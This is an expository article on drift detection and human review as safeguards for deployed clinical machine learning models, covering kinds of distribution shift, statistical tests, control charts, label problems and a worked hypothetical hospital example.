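# Automated drift detection and human review as safeguards for deployed models

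## What changes after a model is deployed, and two ways of noticing

Automated drift detection and human review are two safeguards for deployed machine learning models. These models learn from past cases to make estimates about new ones, such as whether a patient will need intensive care. Developers test a model before release on data from a particular period and set of places. Afterwards, patients, equipment, treatments and record-keeping keep changing, so a model that passed its tests can start to give wrong answers even though nobody has altered it. Drift detection uses statistical tests over many cases to find signs of such changes. In human review, people look at individual cases together with the model's output.

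Many hospitals now do some checking of this kind. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic health records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 79% carried out some evaluation or monitoring after launch (58% for all or most of their models), and 66% named a dedicated committee or task force among those accountable for evaluation. Only about half of the hospitals approached answered the survey, and its question combined one-off evaluation with continuous monitoring, so the 79% is a poor measure of how closely hospitals monitor their models.

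A hypothetical hospital group uses a model to predict whether a newly admitted patient will need intensive care within two days, based on a chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and diagnosis codes. The model scores 10,000 patients a month. In an ordinary month, 600 of them need intensive care, and the model flags 480 of these and misses 120. It also flags 380 patients who do not need it, for a total of 860 flags and 500 errors, an error rate of 5%.

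### Four kinds of change

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs and Y for the correct answer, or label, which comes from a later outcome or an expert's judgment. P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each answer given the inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses this notation to separate three kinds of shift. Data errors are a fourth problem.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The usual clinical example is a new scanner, where the patients are as ill as before but their images look different. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography model on 115,973 past screenings from five British services. The model marked 10.9% of women for recall when the clinic had used a newer machine, against 6.3%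 with an older machine from the same manufacturer. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens. Such a model gives each image a score, and the clinic recalls everyone above a fixed threshold. New equipment can shift the scores of sick and healthy women together. The model still ranks the sick above the healthy about as well as before, but a different share of women now score above the threshold, which changes the balance between missed cancers and needless recalls.

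In label shift, the reverse case, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still uses in January, when the model labels 5% of patients positive. Suppose that in the invented hospital a flu season doubles the number of patients who need intensive care, from 600 to 1,200, and that they look much like the summer's intensive care patients on arrival. The model still catches four in five of them and still wrongly flags about 4% of the other patients. It now misses 240 patients and makes about 356 false flags, so errors rise from 500 to nearly 600 and flags from 860 to about 1,320. The model's risk estimates also become too low. By Bayes' rule, findings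 that meant a 30% risk in summer mean a risk of about 48% in flu season.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, so that the same inputs call for a different answer. New treatments can cause it. Suppose the hospital adopts a drug that keeps half of the deteriorating patients out of intensive care, and the model scores patients before they receive it. The X-rays and blood results look the same as before, and the model still flags 860 patients a month. But 240 of its formerly correct flags are now wrong, and 60 of its former misses are now right, which brings the errors to 680. PREDICT, a tool that estimates breast cancer prognosis, may be a real example. Its developers used data on patients from 1999 to 2003, and *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* gives advances in treatment since then as one likely reason why the tool can overestimate risk in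 high-risk Swedish patients. Other possible reasons include the small number of young women in the original data.

A data error is a fault in recording, converting or transmitting the inputs, so that the model receives wrong values for the patient. Laboratories report blood glucose in either mmol/L or mg/dL, and *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the conversion factor as 18 (for creatinine it is about 11.3, so no single correction suits every test). If one outlying clinic starts sending mmol/L into a field that the model treats as mg/dL, a normal reading of 5.5 mmol/L, which should be converted to 99 mg/dL, is read as 5.5 mg/dL and looks like a medical emergency. If the clinic sends 200 cases a month and the model gets half of them wrong, the hospital's total rises from 500 errors to 590. Wrong and missing units are common in pooled records. *Harmonizing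 Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* found the correct unit on 73.1% of 6.3 billion laboratory records from cancer patients before cleaning; about 7% had no unit.

A real change can fall under more than one heading. Covid-19 vaccination, for example, made the disease rarer and also changed the chance that an infected person would die. This example comes from *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of an expert group at the British medicines regulator. The paper also classes changes in measurement as a form of covariate drift. Data errors still deserve a separate name, because the remedy is to repair the data feed and leave the model alone, whereas concept drift usually calls for recalibration or retraining. The paper points out that a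 fall in accuracy does not by itself identify the cause, since every kind of shift can produce one.

A shift in the data is harmful only if it lowers some stated measure of the model's performance, and a large shift can leave performance intact. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, built a model that warns people with type 1 diabetes of low blood sugar in the coming hour. They sorted test data by pattern of glucose control to imitate changes in users' behavior. Highly variable readings lay furthest from the training data, nearly 40 standard deviations out on a measure that accounts for sample size, yet the model caught a larger share of the coming lows there than usual and raised no more false warnings. Readings that hovered just above the danger line were closer, at about 22 standard deviations, but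 the model gave too many false warnings on them.

### Causes, and who looks for them

For someone running a hospital, sorting changes by their source is more practical. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), groups the causes into technology, population and setting, and behavior. Its supplement lists the studies behind the examples, and some of the effects are large. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated abruptly when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new system recorded identical measurements slightly differently. When American insurers' records moved from one edition of the international disease codes to the next, one diagnostic category in six immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. After new billing rules for sepsis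 were introduced, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, while reported mortality among these patients fell.

The letter's checklist gives two tasks for each cause, one for the governance committee responsible for the hospital's models and one for frontline clinicians. The table shows a selection. Calibration, which appears several times, is the agreement between predicted and actual risk, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome.

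| Change | Governance committee | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: new scanners or laboratory devices | Identify changes of device or protocol in advance | Flag changes in how staff acquire data |
| Technology: new records software | Check how variables map to the model's inputs; after the switch, watch inputs and outputs for statistical changes | Flag mapping errors, and models that behave differently for some patients |
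| Population and setting: new treatments | Monitor accuracy and calibration | Flag models that begin to over- or underpredict risk systematically |
| Population and setting: disease becomes more or less common | Monitor the distribution of diagnoses, accuracy and calibration | Flag over- or underprediction in particular groups of patients |
| Behavior: new payment incentives | Monitor accuracy and calibration; ask departments about coming changes in coding | Flag models that depend on diagnosis codes |
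| Behavior: new clinical routines | Learn of major changes from hospital leadership | Flag subtle changes in practice |

Most of the committee's tasks require statistics on many patients, while most of the clinicians' tasks require knowledge that only people on the ward have. Clinicians can do several of their tasks without looking at the model's output. For example, a nurse who knows that the ward has switched to a new form can report it before the first wrong score appears. Finlayson and colleagues offer the checklist as advice and report no trial of it.

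### Forms of monitoring and of review

Automated monitoring can watch a model's inputs, outputs or performance. Input monitoring compares recent inputs with a reference sample, such as last year's glucose readings, and output monitoring does the same with the model's scores or its monthly count of flags. Neither needs labels, and a test of either kind is called a drift detector. Performance monitoring tracks accuracy, calibration or error rate against known labels. Performance is what the hospital cares about, but it can't be measured this way until the labels exist. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a change in the data and a loss of performance are separate hypotheses and need separate tests.

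The invented hospital has its labels after two days, but labels in breast screening take far longer. Kelly and colleagues used a 39-month follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. Because of this delay, they monitored the model's outputs when they ran the same model silently at two London screening services. After about two weeks, the model was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reset the threshold, which lowered the model's rates to 6.7% and 10%. They had chosen the original threshold with data from 2016, and it no longer suited the patients and images of 2023.

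Human review also takes several forms. In case review, a person examines each case along with the model's output and can correct the output before it takes effect. Reviewing all 10,000 cases at two minutes each would take about two full-time staff. They would also have to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

An audit sample is cheaper. Experts draw, say, 200 past cases a month, establish the right answers and estimate the error rate. If the model is performing as usual, they would expect to find about ten errors. The choice of cases matters. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI "judges" that grade the output of clinical systems. It points out that re-scoring a fixed set of reference cases can reveal a change in the judge but cannot establish that it is still reliable on current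 patients. It recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases.

Frontline reports take the least effort, because a user only has to tell those responsible that the model seems to be behaving wrongly, and someone else investigates. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, likewise recommends that clinicians be able to trigger a review and preserve the clinical story without being expected to carry out the technical investigation.

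### Correcting a case and discovering a fault

Overruling a wrong score corrects one case. It is different from discovering that the model or its data has changed, and either can happen without the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "real-time oversight", as when a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, and "systemic oversight", as when a designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system.

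The clinic using the wrong glucose unit sends about seven cases a day, and the model gets three or four of them wrong. If the doctors there overrule every bad score, no patient suffers, but the fault may still last for months, because each doctor sees odd scores one at a time and has always seen a few. A drift detector set to watch that clinic's glucose readings might signal within days, but it would not correct any scores, and somebody would still have to find the patients with wrong ones.

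Something close to this happened in a Chinese hospital laboratory, with no AI model involved. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women with unit conversion* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pregnant woman whose report showed 547.87 grams of protein in a day's urine. The laboratory's software normally multiplied each result by 0.01 to convert the unit, but it skipped this step whenever the analyzer had attached an alarm code for a very concentrated sample, and staff had deleted the code by hand. Her doctor questioned the result at once because it did not fit the patient, and rang the laboratory. A technician ran the sample again in the same way, got nearly the same number and took it as confirmation. The matter reached the quality supervisor a week later, and an investigation of every step between the analyzer and the report found the conversion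 fault. The corrected figure was 6.34 grams.

Hospitals can narrow this gap by recording what reviewers do. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that logs every input and output so that staff can monitor for drift. The software also lets the doctors who read the images rate any output, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. If ten doctors each reject one score for the same reason, their ten matching entries are stored in one place, but someone has to read them to notice the pattern.

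A comparison of the safeguards should cover what each one catches, how soon, and how many false alarms or how much labor it involves. For a drift detector, the measure of what it catches is its power, the probability that it signals when the change it looks for has occurred. Human review needs two separate measures, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and the chance that they discover the fault behind them. Delay is best measured by the number of patients affected. If the invented model's error rate doubled to 10%, it would produce about 17 additional wrong answers a day, or nearly 120 for every week that the change went unnoticed. A detector that tests each of 30 inputs once a day, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, will signal about nine times a month in a hospital where nothing has changed, and each signal takes up somebody's time. A stricter threshold would reduce false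 alarms, but it would also delay some true signals and miss others.

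## Theory: what statistical monitoring can and cannot detect

A drift detector is a hypothesis test. Its null hypothesis might be that this week's patients come from the same distribution as last year's. The test reduces the two samples to a single number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. It signals drift when this number exceeds a critical value. The monitoring team chooses the critical value to keep the false-alarm rate of a single test, which is the probability that it signals when the null hypothesis is true, small, usually 5%. The test's power, the probability that it signals when the distributions do differ, depends mainly on the size of the change and the number of cases.

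Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should put all their monitoring in this form, because the error rates are then explicit and the results are reproducible, as regulators expect. For the data, the null hypothesis is that the old and new distributions are equal. For performance it is

M(old) − M(new) ≤ τ

where M is accuracy or some other measure and τ is the largest drop that the hospital will accept. The tolerance τ matters because a test with enough data will signal at almost any difference. The data test has no such tolerance, so in a very large hospital system it will keep finding real differences that are too small to affect anyone.

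### One input at a time

The usual test for a single numerical input is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and the new version of this curve:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

For samples of n and m cases, the critical value at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). This formula holds for any continuous input, whatever its distribution.

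Suppose a laboratory result is always positive, and a fault in the data feed starts turning 5% of the values into zeros. The gap between the old and new curves is then 0.05 at zero and smaller everywhere else. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the critical value is 0.061, which is larger than the true gap, so the test signals only when chance differences between the samples push the observed gap above that value. This happens about half the time. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the critical value is 0.027, and the test detects the fault almost every time. The invented hospital scores about 333 patients a day, so it needs three days to collect 1,000 new cases and fifteen days to collect 5,000.

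A rule that counts zeros would be much faster here, because about 17 would arrive on the first day in a field that had never contained one. But somebody has to think of such a rule in advance, whereas the KS test responds to any change in the distribution if the samples are large enough. Guan and colleagues distinguish a shift, which is a property of many cases, from an anomaly, which is a single input so far from the training data that the model can't handle it reliably. A two-sample test is of little use for detecting a single anomaly.

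Pooling can also hide a fault. The clinic that sends glucose readings in the wrong unit supplies 200 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly cases, so its error moves the hospital-wide glucose curve by at most 0.02. The critical value for two monthly samples is 0.019, so even a full month of data may not be enough to detect the error. If the hospital tests the clinic's readings separately, nearly all of them lie below nearly all of the old readings and the gap between the curves is close to 1, so a single day's seven readings would be enough. This approach requires a separate test for every clinic.

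### Many inputs at once

Testing each input separately can't detect a change that affects only which values occur together, however much data is collected. For example, if a software fault attaches each patient's laboratory results to somebody else's record, every result still occurs as often as before. The distribution of each input is therefore the same, and the KS tests miss the fault. Detecting it requires a test on all the inputs jointly.

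One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a formula k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two patients, from 1 for identical records down to nearly 0 for very different ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of shift detectors, use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two records and σ is the median distance in the data. The squared MMD is then

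MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

where each average runs over pairs of different patients. If two old patients have an average similarity of 0.60, two new patients also 0.60, and one old and one new patient 0.55, the result is 0.10. If the distributions are the same, the expected result is zero. An equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits to Gretton and colleagues, explains the name. MMD is the largest difference in mean between the two distributions that any function in a certain family of smooth functions can produce.

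To check whether 0.10 is unusually large, the team can run a permutation test. It pools all the patients, assigns the labels "old" and "new" at random, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random divisions give an MMD at least as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Dolin and colleagues recommend the same procedure for turning other distance measures into statistical tests. The computation for MMD grows with the square of the number of patients, so Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 new cases. The test also loses power as the number of inputs grows, and its result is hard to interpret because a similarity score has no clinical unit.

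A classifier two-sample test is easier to interpret. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

1. Give every old case the label 0 and every new case the label 1.
2. Shuffle the cases and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to tell old cases from new.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
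5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the distributions are the same, nothing distinguishes old cases from new ones and the accuracy will be near 50%. For n test cases it roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above 52.6% is therefore a signal at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is about

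Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.82 is the constant for a 5% level.

In the example with the zeros, the best possible classifier calls every zero new and everything else old, which makes it right 52.5% of the time. With half the cases set aside for training, the power is 47% for samples of 1,000 cases each and 97% for samples of 5,000. These figures are close to those of the KS test, but they assume that the classifier finds the faulty field among all the others. The team can then look at the cases that the classifier most confidently called new, which here would all have a zero in the same field.

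No test is best for every change. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared several tests on samples from a normal distribution and from a Student's t-distribution with the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, did worst because the average ranks do not differ between the two distributions. Rabanser and colleagues simulated many kinds of shift in two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. The best detector overall applied two-sample tests to the class probabilities produced by an already trained classifier. This suggests monitoring a model's outputs first, although these images are very different from hospital records.

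### A stream of labeled errors

When labels arrive steadily, a team can track the errors themselves. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts for this, a tool that hospitals already use for quality assurance and that comes from manufacturing. A chart plots a statistic over time together with limits for its normal variation. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, signals when a single value falls outside the limits, usually three standard deviations from the mean. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses:

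S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − μ − k)

Here e_t is the number of errors on day t, μ is the normal daily number, and k is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero while nothing is wrong. The chart signals when S_t passes a limit h.

The invented hospital has about 16.7 errors on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of about 4. With k = 2, h = 20 and a sum starting at 0, days with 18, 22 and 21 errors would bring the sum to 0, 3.3 and 5.6. If the error rate rises from 5% to 6.2%, or about four more errors a day, the sum climbs by two a day on average and passes 20 after about ten days. A Shewhart chart would signal only on a day with 29 errors or more. At the raised rate, the probability of such a day is about 4%, so the average wait is more than three weeks. With these settings, the CUSUM chart would give a false alarm about once every two years.

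Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated model that forecasts blood pressure from a patient's earlier pressure and heart rate. Beginning with the 30th patient, they slightly changed the average earlier pressure and, more strongly, the relation between the inputs and the outcome, P(Y|X). They ran charts on each input and on the forecast errors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and got a signal at the 35th patient. They could not have determined from a rise in errors alone whether the patients or the relation had changed. To separate the two, they recommend methods that compare the original model with one refitted to recent data, because these respond only to a change in P(Y|X).

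### Fifty tests a day

If the hospital tests 50 inputs every day at the 5% level, it should expect 2.5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Staff who get alarms nearly every day have little reason to investigate any of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each input is now tested at 0.1%. This keeps the daily chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, no matter how the inputs depend on each other, but it also makes the tests less powerful. With samples of 1,000, the critical value of the KS test rises from 0.061 to 0.087, and the chance of detecting the zeros falls from about half to about 4%. With samples of 5,000, the corrected critical value is 0.039, and the test still detects the zeros nearly every time.

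For hospitals with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues point to two newer procedures, SAFFRON and e-BH, which control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With a limit of 10%, two alarms in twenty may be false on average. When many inputs have changed, these procedures are more sensitive than Bonferroni. Accepting some false alarms in exchange for this sensitivity seems sensible for a team that can investigate twenty alarms, but not for one that switches off the model at every alarm.

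Repeated testing is a separate problem, because a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day will produce one about every 20 days. Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running total of evidence. Conformal test martingales, for example, score how unusual each new case is and rank that score among the earlier cases' scores, which yields a number between 0 and 1. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, these numbers are uniformly distributed.

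The monitor then places imaginary bets against uniformity. Suppose it starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the number is below one half, and halves it otherwise. While nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the probability that it reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. If a shift makes numbers below one half occur 70% of the time, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 60 cases. Dolin and colleagues object that hospital data are rarely exchangeable to begin with, because patients at the same site or in the same season resemble each other. They add that such a signal does not identify the kind of shift or the patients affected.

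The result of a test that compares two samples also depends on which cases go in each. If the hospital always tests its latest 5,000 cases, the zeros fill that window only gradually, and the true gap does not exceed the critical value until the ninth day. A window of 1,000 cases fills in three days but misses the fault about half the time. Because results depend on the window in this way, *The Window Dilemma* (2026) concludes that drift detection is ill-posed. An alarm shows at best that the chosen windows look different, and there is usually no record of true drifts to check it against. Better model performance when a detector decides when to retrain does not validate the alarms either, since detectors that signal more often tend to do better anyway, up to a point.

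The criticism is fair for a detector that reports only "drift". It applies less to Dolin and colleagues' performance test, because labels can determine whether accuracy has fallen by more than τ. But the choice of period still affects the answer.

### When the inputs stay the same

The main limit of drift detectors concerns concept drift, and it has a short proof. Consider any monitor that uses only inputs. It may apply any statistic to any number of cases, and it may include the model's outputs, because the model computes these from the inputs. Write the monitor as a rule φ that takes the old inputs R and the new inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and returns 1 for a signal and 0 otherwise. The probability of a signal is

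P(φ(R, X₁, …, Xₙ) = 1)

This expression does not include the correct answers Y, so the probability depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If P(Y|X) changes but the input distribution does not, the probability of a signal is the same as if nothing had changed, which is the false-alarm rate. A more sophisticated test or a larger sample does not change this.

The new drug in the invented hospital was a change of this kind. A drift detector with a 5% false-alarm rate still has only a 5% chance of signaling after the drug is introduced. Performance monitoring detects the change easily, because the rise from 500 to 680 errors a month is about eight times the normal standard deviation of about 22. If the hospital records the drug as an input, a drift detector may pick up the new treatment, but its signal wouldn't show whether the treatment made the model worse.

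*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument and tests it in two application domains. When only P(Y|X) changed, none of its label-free indicators moved in any period. In practice, concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixtures among the changes that are detectable without labels. However, the detector responds to the change in the inputs, and the size of that change may be unrelated to how much the correct answers have changed.

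Many monitors reduce each case to a single score and then test the scores, so they cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves that even a theoretically ideal score has this problem. When two inputs follow a joint normal distribution, their means can move any distance along a certain line without changing the distribution of the scores. In simulations, a very large shift of this kind produced no unusual values in the betting monitor.

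In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry took a monitor set up for handwritten digits and gave it only handwritten letters whose scores matched those of the digits. Every image was of the wrong kind, but the monitor found no evidence of a change. The paper also proves that the problem disappears if the score is the likelihood ratio between the old and new distributions, but using that score requires knowing the new distribution in advance.

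Hallberg Szabadváry constructed these shifts on purpose, so it is less clear how often this matters in practice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge such cases are trivial to construct for any method that compresses its inputs, but guess they are very unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the monitor. That seems plausible for a score that summarizes all the inputs. But a hospital that tracks only its monthly number of flags is much more exposed, because extra false flags in one department can easily offset missing flags in another.

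### Estimating performance without labels

A team that can't wait for labels may try to estimate the model's current performance from the inputs. One method, importance weighting, takes old cases with known labels and gives more weight to the kinds of patient that have become more common. Suppose 20% of last year's patients were over 70, and the model was wrong for 9% of them and 4% of the others, or 5% overall. If 40% of this month's patients are over 70, the estimated error rate is 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 4% = 6%. The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. For the new drug, the estimated error rate would not change, because the inputs are the same as before.

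Another method estimates the error rate from the model's own confidence. If an unflagged patient has an estimated risk of 30%, there should be a 30% chance that the model has missed a case, and averaging these chances of error over all patients gives an expected error rate. This requires the model to be calibrated on the current patients, which monitoring is supposed to check. In the invented flu season, the model's risk estimates are too low, so the method would underestimate how many cases the model misses.

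If the change is a label shift, the hospital can estimate how common the outcome has become from the number of flags. The model flags 80% of patients who need intensive care and 4% of those who do not, so if a share π of all patients need it, the model will flag 0.80π + 0.04(1 − π) of them. In the flu season it flags 13.2%, which correctly gives π = 12%. This idea comes from Lipton and colleagues, and Rabanser and colleagues' output tests build on it. After the drug is introduced, the same formula would still give 6%, although only 3% of patients now need intensive care. The hospital cannot tell from the flags alone which of the two situations it is in.

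*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures how inaccurate performance estimates become when a team makes the wrong assumption about why the data changed. The model it tests predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, a simulated failure to join two database tables set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, although their behavior had not changed. The paper compares importance weighting with optimal transport, which makes the opposite assumption, that the recorded values have changed but the people and their outcomes have not. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged users who do cancel) with the share of cancellations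 that the model catches.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed table join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, or when both changes occurred, the team would have done better to assume that performance had not changed. Importance weighting failed on the data error because it treated users with false zeros as truly inactive, and inactive users are more likely to cancel. Leest and colleagues therefore propose recording what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether a join succeeded, and reproducing known faults on old labeled data before estimating anything. In the hospital, reproducing the fault would mean converting the units in a copy of last year's glucose readings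 and counting the model's extra mistakes.

### Trying to ignore harmless shifts

Several recent methods try to signal only when a shift is likely to hurt the model's performance. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, D3M, which relies on disagreement between models. Models that fit the training data well should mostly agree on patients similar to those in the training data. They can disagree on patients for whom the training data leave the answer open, and when they do, the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

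During training, the last layer of a neural network learns a range of plausible answers instead of a single one, so the team can draw many alternative versions of the model. During calibration, the monitor takes repeated samples of familiar cases and records, for each sample, the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. In use, it computes the same rate for recent patients and raises an alert if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded rates. For example, if the highest disagreement rate was below 8% in 950 of 1,000 familiar samples and is 11% this week, the monitor raises an alert. A new scanner that changes the images but not the versions' answers should not trigger an alert.

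Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct answers. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents an earlier test of this kind. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it also provably detects harmful shifts, but it needs the original training data during monitoring and isn't guaranteed to ignore harmless ones. The proof about concept drift applies to both methods, because all the versions of the model learned from patients treated before the new drug and will agree on the outdated answer.

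A few labels remove this obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the deployed model on them. This directs the expert to where trouble is most likely, but it doesn't estimate the overall error rate, because the cases are deliberately unrepresentative.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small random sample of true labels with many artificial ones. A second model, which may be a large language model, supplies artificial labels for all cases. Suppose the hospital's model has an error rate of 7% according to these labels. On 200 randomly chosen cases with true labels, the artificial labels give 13 errors and the true ones give 10, so the artificial labels overstate the error rate by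 1.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 5.5%. This estimate is unbiased even if the artificial labels are poor, because their quality affects only its precision.

The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. These bounds remain valid however often the team checks them. Because the method uses true labels, it can detect concept drift, and its false-alarm guarantee does not require the model to be calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues consider hard to validate.

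The design is slow to detect late changes because the "current" rate is an average over the whole time since monitoring began. If the error rate is 5% for a year and then doubles to 10%, this average takes three months to rise by one percentage point. A hospital could restart the calculation periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Late, missing and altered labels

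Performance monitoring depends on labels, which can be flawed or arrive late. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. Dolin and colleagues mention other substitutes, such as billing codes and laboratory results, but caution that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time. For example, a change in billing rules could be mistaken for a change in the model.

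Labels may also be missing for particular kinds of patients. Suppose a hospital performs a confirmatory test only on the patients its model flags. It can then count false flags but not missed cases, so its figures would look the same if misses doubled from 120 to 240 a month. Dolin and colleagues recommend active labeling, in which the team chooses the most informative cases for an expert to label. This makes better use of the expert's time, but the team must account for how it chose the cases when it analyzes the results.

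Treatment creates a harder problem, because doctors who act on a prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, so its precision is 40%. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those 40 from deteriorating, measured precision falls to 20%, although the model is as good as before. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective model will therefore seem to get worse faster.

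The outcomes alone do not distinguish this success from a real failure. If the model had degraded so that only 20 of its 100 flags were justified, and the treatment did nothing, measured precision would also be 20%. The monitor can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If doctors grow tired of the flags and stop acting on them, more flagged patients deteriorate and measured precision rises back toward 40%, so the monitor shows an improvement while patients are worse off. Retraining on such records can make the model worse. In an example from Dolin and colleagues, extra care prevents readmissions, and a model can wrongly learn that the patients were at low risk.

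Statistically, the best remedy is to withhold the model's predictions from the doctors of a randomly chosen group of patients and compare those predictions with the patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital, withholding 5% of predictions would hide about 43 flags a month, and about 24 of the flagged patients would go on to need intensive care without their doctors having seen the warning. The hospital would still know the precision for that month only to within about 15 percentage points either way. Feng and colleagues say that the ethics of such a design need examination. The alternative is to use causal inference to estimate what would have happened without treatment. This withholds nothing but relies on strong assumptions, such as that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. For continuous monitoring, these assumptions have to hold at every point in time.

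## Theory: what human review of cases can and cannot detect

A hospital's records never contain everything its doctors know, and a reviewer can use what the records leave out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a model that receives only the inputs X and an expert who also has further information U, such as how ill the patient looks. Suppose 100 patients have identical inputs, and 30 of them will need intensive care. Any model must give all 100 the same score. A doctor examines them and is worried about 50. Of those, 22 go on to need intensive care, compared with 8 of the other 50. Her judgment contains information that no model could compute from X, even if she predicts less accurately than the model over all patients. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tests for such information by checking whether the expert's judgments still predict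 outcomes among cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish.

Researchers have known since at least 1954 that simple formulas often predict better than experts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests that people still make most high-stakes predictions partly because they have information that the formulas lack.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much radiologists benefit from a clinical history that the AI model did not use. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without the history. The history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, an opaque patch may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. With the history, the average gap between the radiologists' estimates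 and a standard set by five specialists shrank by 4.0%. The gain is small, and the specialists had read the same history, which may have made agreement with them easier.

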